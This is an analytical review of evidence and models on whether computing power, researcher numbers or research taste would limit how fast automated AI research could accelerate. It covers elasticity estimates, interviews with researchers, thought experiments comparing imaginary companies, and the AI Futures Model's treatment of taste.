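| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

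They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but changing how they calculated compute prices lowered the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 indicates complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell the difference. The finding of strong substitution therefore depends on the price data as well as the choice of equation.

The last row corrects for another problem. If researchers become better at using chips, their wages and the compute per researcher may both rise, and this would look like a response to prices in the equation. Whitfill and Wu used wages for skilled workers in each company's area to isolate price changes that the company's own research hadn't caused. The gap between the two versions remained.

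The paper leaves the choice between the versions open, though Whitfill and Wu said in an earlier write-up that they would pick the one with frontier-scale experiments if they had to choose. The data for raw compute are better, but adding the size of training runs to that equation changed σ, which should not have happened if the equation were right. The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

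Neither version measures how good people's decisions are. Whitfill and Wu mention choosing experiments carefully as one way labour could replace compute, but their data cover only how many people a company employed and roughly what it paid them. A laboratory that doubled its staff and another that hired a few people with excellent research taste would look quite different in these records, even if both gained the same amount.

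### Do estimates from factories apply?

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, people who expected compute to limit AI research relied on estimates from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If the same value held for AI research, even unlimited AI labour would make progress at most about six times as fast as today.

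Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, argues that factories are a poor guide to AI research. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a model a hundredth of the size or stopping a bad experiment early. He also points out that most estimates cover short periods, when a factory that suddenly gets more workers has not yet reorganised to use them well, so labour looks like a poor replacement for machines. Estimates of the elasticity are higher over longer periods because companies have time to reorganise. Davidson suggests that fast AI systems could reorganise a laboratory's research in days or weeks.

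A sceptic can reply that a laboratory would have to test its new working methods, which would also require chips. How much this weakens Davidson's argument depends on whether the main difficulty is designing the methods or checking that they work, because faster thinking would help much more with designing them than with checking them.

Davidson's broader objection is that the CES formula assumes a shortage of one input holds back all of research. He thinks AI could improve by several routes, such as better-designed experiments, better software around a trained model, or models that help to produce their own training data, and progress needs only one route that uses little compute. He may be right, but the Moshi figures are a reason for caution. The main speech model, which took a new approach, needed far more experimentation relative to its final run than the fairly standard text model did.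 An unfamiliar route could therefore take a lot of compute to explore, even if it takes little to use afterwards.

He claims that compute is unlikely to be a limit in the early stages, but he doesn't rule out that it will become one later. He gives a 10–40% chance that automated research would raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That range is his judgement, and he says that compute could also become a limit much sooner.

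### Can small experiments replace large ones?

In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If they can predict the result of a frontier-scale experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. This factor has no effect on σ as long as it stays fixed. But an AI system that was better than people at predicting large results from small ones would increase the factor. If experiments half the size became just as informative, the laboratory could run twice as many on the same chips. Better judgement can therefore relax the compute limit in this model, even when researchers and large experiments are perfect complements.

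Better algorithms don't have the same effect, because they also improve the frontier training run. If useful experiments have to keep pace with that run, each still takes the same share of the laboratory's chips.

Davidson doubts that large experiments are so important. Over the past decade, the biggest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer frontier-scale experiments each year. He argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments had been the limit, and it didn't. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, while the supply of chips has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If both rates held over the same period, the number of frontier-scale experiments the world could run would fall by 18–34% a year.

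That counts against the view that large experiments limit progress, but it doesn't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Staff numbers and training runs both grew quickly during the same period, and either could have made up for having fewer large experiments. On this point, Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) had been faster for large models than for small ones. They estimated the rate at 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times a year at small scale. After five years at those rates, a frontier model would need about a hundredth of the original compute to reach the same level, and a small model about an eighth.

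If that pattern holds, many of the most valuable improvements show little benefit in small trials, so a laboratory that ran only small trials would tend to reject them. Cunningham and colleagues offer another possible explanation. Developers knew that their next models would be larger, so they may have looked for methods that worked well at that size. With a fixed supply of chips, they might instead look for improvements at the current size and find them.

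### Bob and his chips

A comment on Davidson's note raised a different problem for the CES formula. Imagine a company that has all of today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a typical employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. If Bob set both inputs to 1 for his own company, weighted them equally and used a ρ of −0.4, he would conclude that billions of brilliant researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as he does, but real laboratories already work far more than six times as fast as Bob would.

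The mistake in Bob's case is giving labour and compute equal weights. That means a little more of either would help equally, which cannot be true for one slow person with a warehouse of chips. Suppose Bob represents one ten-thousandth of today's research labour and that equal weights are right for today's laboratories. With the same ρ, the formula then gives a pace today of about 1,900 times Bob's and a ceiling of about 10,600 times Bob's pace. The formula can describe both Bob's company and today's laboratories, but it needs very different weights for each.

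To justify equal weights for today, Davidson argues that neither researchers nor compute can be close to useless, because laboratories pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more compute. This makes equal weights a reasonable rough guess, but it doesn't prove they are right.

Bob's example also shows a tension between the formula and the historical record. Over the past decade or so, compute for AI experiments has grown far more than the number of researchers, and companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 reflects this pattern. If compute and researchers were strong complements, compute should have become plentiful relative to labour, and its share of budgets should have shrunk. Davidson accepted that the record counts against the simple version of the formula, but he thought it counts less against the version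 with frontier-scale experiments, because the number of those has not grown in the same way.

More years of spending and hiring records are unlikely to settle whether computing power is the limit, because they would still show only what companies bought. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare what they achieve. Using AI agents as the extra labour would make the trial cheaper. The cheapest option they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

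## How much faster would research go with unlimited thinking and the same computing power?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews in which five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, answered an extreme version of this question. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each person at their company. Each copy had that person's skills and thought 30 times faster, so the company had 900 times as much thinking to put into research. In the scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies ran on separate, additional chips.

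Most of the five expected the running time of experiments to be the main limit. One said that experiments already had to wait for chips, so more thinking would not speed up research enormously. Even so, they guessed that AI would progress between 2 and 20 times faster, and they stressed how unsure they were.

The interviewers first asked each researcher how much faster one of their past projects, lasting at least a month, would have gone. They then asked how long several years' worth of normal progress would take. The table shows the answers as multiples of the normal pace. It also includes the researchers' guesses about better-designed experiments, which apply only to the experimental part of a project.

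| Researcher | Own past project | AI progress overall | Better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | Less than the 1.5 to 2 from removing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 |
| 5 | No figure | 3 to 10 | 1.1 to 1.15 |

They disagreed about whether the gains would last. Researcher 4 thought the copies would make three years' progress in under four months but would need three or four years to make ten years' progress. Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speedups over longer periods. One of the five argued that once the company had used up the easy improvements, returns would shrink without more compute. Another expected a shift as large as the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading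 to it.

In the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour makes progress twice as fast if ρ is about −1 and 20 times as fast if ρ is about −0.07. Those two values span most of the range in dispute, so the interviews do little to settle it. The five interviewees were also a small and probably skewed sample. The interviewers found them through their own professional networks and thought they were most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

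### How extra thinking could save compute

The interviewers then asked how the copies might get around a shortage of chips. One way is to avoid wasted runs. Some runs fail because of coding errors, and others work but answer a question that turns out to be misguided. One researcher thought avoiding misguided questions would save a lot of computing power. Large runs lose little time to coding errors, because teams usually try a smaller version first. The copies could also watch every run and stop the unpromising ones early.

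Another way is to run many more small experiments. Writing the code usually takes the most effort in a small experiment, so fast coding would make these much easier to run. Guesses about the gain from using smaller experiments wherever possible ranged from 5% to a factor of ten. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

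The researchers disagreed most about the value of allocating chips and people better. Researcher 3 thought it could speed up an entire project by a factor of 10 to 100, while researcher 4 said it didn't matter very much. One argument for a large gain was that human companies communicate badly, with executives who hold up information and teams that spend time on work of doubtful value. One argument for a small gain was that companies already manage their chips carefully, especially for large experiments.

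Like Davidson, some interviewees thought the copies could turn to work that needs little compute, such as writing better prompts or producing training data for the next model. One added that fine-tuning (a short round of extra training that specialises a model) was held back more by a lack of talent than a lack of chips.

Multiplying these guesses together does not reproduce the researchers' overall estimates. Researcher 3's lowest figures for four kinds of saving multiply to 400, far above their conservative estimate of 8 to 11 for a whole project. Researcher 5's figures multiply to about 1.5 at most, yet researcher 5 expected progress to be 3 to 10 times faster. The estimates for whole projects and for overall progress are therefore safer to use than any total calculated from the separate savings.

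The guesses about experimental design are the most relevant to human choice. One researcher expected little from better design because many people already choose experiments well, and noise in the results limits how good anyone can become at it. Another interviewee said that choosing almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". But one researcher thought a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest, and that the copies might pick more of those.

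### What other researchers expect

For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic laboratories about their daily work. All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two thought that agents would be able to turn a plain description of an experiment into working code within that time. By contrast, one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

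The two optimists look right about coding, and it took about two years. The eight were also right that choosing directions would be harder to automate. They said this planning takes little of a researcher's time but is crucial to a project's productivity, so the hours AI saves could be a poor measure of the speedup. Owen left open how much whole projects would speed up with faster coding, partly because compute might limit them.

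A larger study came after AI agents had begun to work on software by themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were at universities, and the other five were at nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. The 14 main questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether the process would reinforce itself, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and rules mattered, but none called for a numerical estimate of the speedup.

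In 16 of the interviews, researchers discussed possible limits on progress toward autonomous AI research, including compute in 11 and data in five. In 15 interviews, researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce plenty of both.

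Of the eleven participants who mentioned compute, some saw it as an engineering problem that larger systems would solve, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. The count therefore doesn't measure how many thought compute sets the pace. Field also sorted the answers into themes without a second person to check the sorting.

A few participants did describe people as the limit. A researcher at a frontier company called human time "a very key constraint on progress" and expected that constraint to disappear once models could evaluate their own answers. A professor predicted that when AI systems can complete whole research cycles, people will become the bottleneck and companies will try to remove them. Both were mainly describing a stage that AI had not yet reached.

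Forecasters are more cautious when they also have to judge whether the scenario will happen. In METR (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave 8%. These figures are compatible with the guesses of 2 to 20, because Forethought's interviewees could assume full automation.

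### Three companies with equal compute

It is hard to have reliable intuitions about a company that thinks 900 times as much as any real one. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), suggest starting with a company that thinks much less. They compare three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
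| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Typical range at a fast-growing frontier company | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and an H100-year is the work that one does in a year. NormalCorp stands for a frontier company of the near future. AutomatedCorp stands for the same company after AIs that think 50 times faster than people have taken over the research. They do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, and the chips seem 50 times slower to them, so the table gives them fewer chips for a longer time.

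The argument begins by comparing SlowCorp with NormalCorp. Both have the same amount of compute, but SlowCorp has only about 15 person-years of work, compared with NormalCorp's 4,000. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's whole output in a tenth of a year or less. If so, NormalCorp's additional time, staff and talent make it at least ten times as productive.

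AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp in much the same way that NormalCorp improves on SlowCorp. It has better researchers and 50 times as much time, the same ratio as between NormalCorp and SlowCorp. Its staff is also 50 times as large, whereas NormalCorp's is only five times as large as SlowCorp's. The larger increase allows for the difficulty of dividing work among more people. If output rises with headcount to the power 0.7 in the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp and 0.3 in the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, each increase in staff multiplies output by about three. Greenblatt concludes that the second step should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times.

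By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation. But anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp hardly faster, needs to explain why extra thinking stops helping at just the level today's companies have reached. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times slower than people, have no researchers better than our median, and own about as much compute as we do. For them, automating research would mean becoming like us. He argues that we should expect about as much from automating our research as they should from automating theirs, unless there is a specific reason to think the gains run out at human speed.

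### Does the symmetry hold?

In the CES formula, it holds only if ρ is 0. The next table shows the effect of multiplying or dividing NormalCorp's research labour by 100, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| ρ | With a hundredth of the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times slower | 10 times faster |
| −0.2 | 17 times slower | 6 times faster |
| −0.4 | 26 times slower | 3.9 times faster |
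| −1 | 51 times slower | 2 times faster |

Someone who believes labour and compute are complements can therefore expect SlowCorp to do terribly and AutomatedCorp to do only moderately well, without contradiction. Greenblatt and Lifland recognise this possibility and compare it to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of the water would produce far less wheat, but one with 100 times the water would produce little more. A company that divides its budget sensibly between chips and salaries may be in a similar position, since it has already roughly balanced the two.

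Greenblatt doubts that this makes much difference. The compute behind AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system, so he finds it hard to believe that research works well only within a narrow range of ratios of people to chips. He adds that companies cannot get much faster or better employees just by paying more, so there is no reason for the present level of human ability to be a natural balance point.

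In the comments on *Slow corporations*, one reader objected that the number of frontier-scale experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's second estimate relies on, had not grown in this way. Greenblatt replied, with low confidence, that an automated company could choose a smaller frontier, with training runs of about 10^25 calculations, roughly a thousandth of what it could otherwise run, and do many experiments close to that size. He estimated that it would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which he thought bearable. The reader agreed that the strategy was plausible but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2.

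A different objection is that SlowCorp would do badly for reasons unrelated to slow thinking. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody today knows how to use that many. It also could not complete an ordinary large training run, which takes more than a week. But if AI research had always had so many chips and so few people, companies would have developed other methods. The reader who raised this objection imagined training runs that finish in a day and far more automation of routine tests. With those methods, SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less, so the expected gain from AutomatedCorp would be correspondingly smaller.

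The growth in compute since AlexNet is only a partial answer, because companies had years to adjust to it. AutomatedCorp would also have plenty of time to adjust, as the same reader accepted. The objection therefore weakens the evidence for a tenfold gain, but it doesn't show that the real gain would be small. The reader tried to picture the better-adapted SlowCorp but had no clear intuition about its speed, and it is hard to form a clearer one.

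Other readers doubted that AutomatedCorp could use so many researchers. One suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of managing them would grow faster than their number, and so thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one. The reply was that such losses might be severe, but AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and better. Even if output rises only with headcount to the power 0.4, which is a harsh assumption, having 50 times as many workers is worth as much as making each worker about five times faster. The 50-fold gain in thinking speed comes on top of that.

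Another commenter questioned the value of that speed, suspecting that thinking longer about an experiment's design soon stops helping and that researchers acquire taste mostly by running experiments. If so, AutomatedCorp's researchers would have fifty years to think but learn from only one year of results.

### Dividing research among many workers

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, generalizes the worry about repeated insights. He points out that a company with twice the workers and machines can at least make twice as much of everything, and the second robot is as useful as the first, whereas two teams that discover the same algorithm add no more than one would. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine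 the results.

Most models of self-sustaining acceleration leave out limits on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that better AI could increase research labour fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Trammell says models of this type assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. He finds this implausible because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

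He therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, which covers the tools and methods that let researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work, such as software for running teams of agents. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or these tools and methods. If a laboratory's tools can coordinate only 10,000 agents, adding another 10,000 won't produce more useful research until the tools improve.

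Whether research keeps accelerating then depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the supply of AI researchers, the standard conclusion holds. If they improve more slowly than that supply grows, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly. If they support only ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Trammell does not say which case is likely, and he thinks we can't tell from past growth rates, because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit until now.

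For AI research, he names two obstacles. The first is that some computations have to wait for others, however many chips there are. With the 12.5-day cycle from earlier, a team can complete 29 experiments in a year if each depends on the one before. It could complete 34 if choosing experiments took no time, and 45 if people and agents did all their work instantly. More researchers cannot raise that number unless they find a way to shorten the run or make the steps independent.

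The second obstacle is coordination. In 1975, the computer scientist Fred Brooks proposed that the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this rule to teams of people and AI. One of Forethought's interviewees also worried that the copies might create work for each other through code review.

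AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and records without months of training. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. But copies also tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. Later training could make AI teams more varied than human ones, but Trammell considers their sameness a severe limitation today.

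An experiment could measure part of this. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how many agents can work usefully with the current tools. Repeating the test with better tools would show how quickly that number can rise.

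### If people still chose

In Forethought's scenario and at AutomatedCorp, AI chooses the experiments and does all the other work. A guess of ten times faster therefore doesn't show how much of the speedup would remain if people kept choosing the experiments. Forethought's copies also have the same skills as the employees they replace, so they would choose better only because they had more time and could read more. An autonomy rule could keep some of that benefit, since agents could study the options at length and let a person make the choice.

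Coordination makes such a rule harder to assess. Someone has to send research teams in different directions, or they will find the same things. A few people could do this for a few dozen teams. With thousands of fast-moving teams, they would have to leave individual experiments to agents, or their attention would limit how many teams were useful.

A comment on *Slow corporations* comes closest to describing the trade-off between thinking and running experiments. If SlowCorp's staff spend a day deciding what to run before starting any experiments, they waste a seventh of the company's compute. At NormalCorp, a day's delay wastes less than 0.3%. The commenter noted that whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much thinking about earlier results improves the next set of tests.

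## How much progress does a better choice of experiment buy?

Spending a day deciding what to run is worthwhile only if it leads to a better experiment. A bad choice does more harm when chips are scarce, so human choice can slow research even when computing power is the limit.

### Choosing from eight ideas

Suppose a team has eight ideas for experiments, all needing the same amount of compute. The team would learn little from most of them and a lot from a few. An exponential distribution with a mean of 1 has roughly this shape, with about 37% of ideas worth more than 1 and 5% worth more than 3.

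Someone who picks at random gets an average value of 1 from each run. A perfect judge who has n ideas, and chips for only one of them, gets an average of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

That comes to 1 for a single idea, 1.5 for two, 2.08 for four and 2.72 for eight. Doubling the number of ideas adds between 0.5 and 0.7, so going from one idea to two raises the value by half, but going from 500 to 1,000 raises it by only a tenth.

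The next table keeps the eight ideas and varies how many the chips can run.

| Runs the chips allow | Total value, random choice | Total value, perfect choice | Advantage of perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | none |
| 4 | 4 | 6.54 | 1.63 times |
| 2 | 2 | 4.44 | 2.22 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 times |

When a lab has enough chips to run only half its ideas, choosing at random loses half the value of running them all, while a perfect judge loses 18%. The judge's advantage per run grows as chips get scarcer. The judge's total advantage is largest when chips are moderately scarce, because a lab that can do only one run gets little research done whoever chooses.

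Amdahl's law doesn't limit the gain from choosing better experiments, because researchers learn more from each one. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that is superb at choosing experiments but worse than people at carrying them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, such a system can more than double the speed of research. Removing the two days of human choice from the 12.5-day cycle speeds up research by a factor of only 1.19.

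### Imperfect judges

Real judges make mistakes. When a team has two ideas, the better one is worth 1.5 on average and the worse one 0.5. A judge who picks the better one with probability p gets

1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p

If choosing experiments by coin toss yields 1 unit of progress, a judge who is right 60% of the time yields 1.1, and one who is right 70% of the time yields 1.2, or 9% more than the 60% judge. Even perfect judgement is only 50% better than the coin toss, so large gains have to come from choosing among many ideas or from a few outstanding ideas.

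The formula assumes that a judge is as likely to be wrong when one idea is far better as when the two are nearly equal. For a judge who is right 75% of the time, it gives 1.25. If all the mistakes fall on the closest pairs, they barely lower the average, which is 1.47. If they all fall on the most unequal pairs, the average is 0.90, which is worse than tossing a coin. A cautious committee that ranks ordinary proposals well but turns down the strange one that would have worked is closer to the second case. Tests of AI systems' taste have the same problem, because an accuracy score doesn't measure how much progress is lost to the mistakes.

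A laboratory can also use compute to choose better between ideas. Suppose a small trial of each idea takes a tenth of the compute of a full run. Trying both ideas and then running the winner takes the compute of 1.2 full runs and yields 0.5 + p, where p is now the accuracy of the trials. This yields more per unit of compute than picking at random only if the trials identify the better idea more than 70% of the time. A researcher who picks the better idea 70% of the time without trials gets the same 1.2 from a single run.

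### What the example leaves out

Experiments differ in the chip time they need as well as in their value. An idea worth 3 that occupies the chips for six weeks is a worse choice than an idea worth 1 that occupies them for one week. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a simulation that Lifland wrote in early 2024, which used much the same selection rule as the example. A research team with a taste of T draws T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the one with the largest expected gain in algorithmic efficiency per week of design, coding and analysis. The ranking leaves out running time, an omission the document describes as not ideal. A person who ranked ideas that way at a laboratory short of chips would run too many experiments that need a lot of chip time.

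The example also treats the ideas as independent. If all eight are versions of one idea, the best will be barely better than the average. And some experiments are valuable mainly because they show which others to run, so their value depends on what the team does next.

The shape of the distribution affects the result more than any other assumption. The table gives the average value of the best idea under three shapes, each with a mean of 1. In the long-tailed one (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2), the share of ideas above a given value falls to a quarter each time that value doubles.

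| Number of ideas | Even spread from 0 to 2 | Exponential | Long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 2.72 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.19 | 8.87 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 7.49 | 28.0 |

Choosing experiments better adds little if the candidates' values are spread evenly, but a great deal if a few are worth far more than the rest. The gap between these two cases is small when there are two ideas to choose from and enormous when there are a thousand. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much better choices could add, and they may have been picturing different distributions. AI agents make this disagreement more important because they can generate thousands of candidate experiments.

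### How much better are the best researchers?

The example compares a perfect judge with a random one, but real researchers fall between the two. It is more useful to compare a laboratory's best researchers with its typical ones. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a speedup of 4 times. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, of which choosing and interpreting experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25.

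That gap is large compared with the gains in the selection example. Suppose the median researcher's experiments are as good as the better of two ideas. To do 3.25 times as well through selection alone, a top researcher would always have to pick the best of about 73 ideas if their values are exponentially distributed, or the best of about 24 if the distribution is long-tailed. More likely, top researchers start with better ideas and also learn more from the results.

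Eight friends' answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and people who think they are good at choosing experiments may overrate how much that skill matters. But the answers are about differences the respondents had seen between colleagues with similar access to chips.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project published in December 2025, bases a forecast on this gap. It assigns a taste of 1 to the median researcher at a leading company and 3.7 to a researcher at the 99.9th percentile. Between these two points, taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by about 1.53.

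Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations on the same scale. The AI replaces every researcher it outperforms, and the company's overall taste is the average across the AI and the remaining researchers. The table follows from these assumptions.

| AI's rank among the researchers | AI's taste | Company's taste compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
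| 16th percentile | 0.65 | 1.02 times |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.12 times |
| 84th percentile | 1.53 | 1.46 times |
| 98th percentile | 2.33 | 2.14 times |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.38 times |

An AI as good as the median researcher improves the company's choices by just 12%, and only if managers know which staff it outperforms. Most of the gain comes as AI surpasses the company's better researchers. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI reaches the median at about the time it has made coding ten times faster, so for some time people would still make most of the worthwhile choices while AI wrote nearly all the code.

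The model multiplies taste by experiment throughput, which it calculates from coding labour and experiment compute using a CES formula like the one discussed earlier, with a median ρ of −0.155. The modellers are very unsure how much unlimited coding labour alone could speed up research, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times.

The model raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so compute also has diminishing returns. Once coding labour is so plentiful that only chips limit throughput, doubling the chips makes research 1.57 times as fast, whereas doubling taste makes it twice as fast. Moving from median to top taste would then speed up research as much as having 7.5 times the chips. These are assumptions rather than measurements, but they show how someone can accept that compute is the limit and still think it matters enormously who chooses the experiments.

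### When better taste produces better taste

An AI with better taste helps build a more capable successor, whose taste is better still. The modellers ask whether this loop could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and no further improvement in coding. They call that outcome a taste-only singularity.

Two numbers decide it. The first, m, is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The second, β (beta), measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. If S is algorithmic efficiency, the model says

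growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

With chips and coding fixed, research effort rises only through taste, which is proportional to S^m. The growth rate is therefore proportional to S^(m − β), so each improvement speeds up the next if m is larger than β and slows it down if m is smaller.

At the modellers' median values of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, doubling algorithmic efficiency improves taste by 19%, but keeping up the same rate of progress then takes 24% more research effort. The improvement in taste doesn't quite make up for the extra effort needed, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before. The estimates are uncertain enough that successive doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations.

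*Takeoff Forecast* had given a more optimistic picture of the loop, in which each doubling of AI's effect on research took only about 70% as long as the last. Most of the change since then comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI taste improves. The modellers based that estimate on how fast AI systems had moved through the range of human performance on various other measures, which assumes that taste will improve in the same way. They describe their estimate of β as fairly aggressive.

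The value of m also depends on the gap in taste between researchers, because that gap sets how much each standard deviation is worth. If the best researchers had 5.3 times the median researcher's taste instead of 3.7 times, and nothing else changed, m would equal β and the loop would be at the threshold of accelerating. Surveys of a dozen people or fewer can hardly distinguish 3.7 from 5.3.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar condition, in which progress accelerates only if r, the returns to software research, is greater than 1. In the taste-only case, r corresponds to m/β, which is about 0.79 at the median values. But the modellers say Forethought measures every improvement in AI as an equivalent number of extra workers, and they think the quality of taste is a more natural unit.

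Progress would not be slow even if the condition were not met, because in practice companies keep adding chips. In many simulations without a taste-only singularity, AI still far surpasses human ability within a few years. In METR's simpler model, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 even though taste is never automated.

### A few people set the direction

Averaging taste over all researchers understates the influence of the best ones. One reader who went through the model with its developers pointed out that the best 0.3% of researchers surely contribute more than 0.3% of a company's taste, because they set directions that everyone else follows.

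The modellers accepted the point. They had meant to replace the simple average with something better but ran out of time. They said a faithful version would be complicated and would have to track how much compute each person and each AI controls. They also noted that the model ignores the possibility that people and AI choose better together than either does alone.

The correction greatly reduces what AI adds before it matches the leaders. Suppose half of a company's taste comes from leaders at the 99.9th percentile and half from the ordinary average. An AI at the 84th percentile then improves the company's choices by 10%, compared with 46% in the table. Until AI overtakes the leaders, the company would lose little by letting AI pick the daily experiments and leaving the research questions to its best people. After that, the gain from AI is no longer small, and keeping the leaders in charge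 would hold back the whole company.

### Taste beyond the human range

The same reader doubted how the model treats AI that is better than any person. On the lognormal scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 50 times that researcher's taste. The reader had "no idea" whether this figure was realistic.

The modellers replied that the full model includes an upper limit on taste, so growth slows before it reaches levels that high. They defended the lognormal scale only around the human range, where answers from 12 people suggested that a standard deviation near the top is worth about as much as one nearer the middle. The modellers advised taking this "with a huge grain of salt". Even if it is right, it shows only that taste has not levelled off among the people a company employs, and the dispute is about levels well above theirs.

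Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that it is possible to be at least a thousand times better than the best humans at choosing experiments alone. They saw no sign of diminishing returns at the top of the human range and no reason why evolution should have stopped near the limit. They guessed that a thousand or a million Earths would contain someone with ten times the research taste of today's best researcher, but called this reasoning highly speculative. Their forecast still relies on this kind of extrapolation. To estimate the effect of an AI two such gaps above the best researcher, they squared the survey's figure of 3.25 for one gap, got roughly ten, and raised their predicted speedup from 25 times to 250 times.

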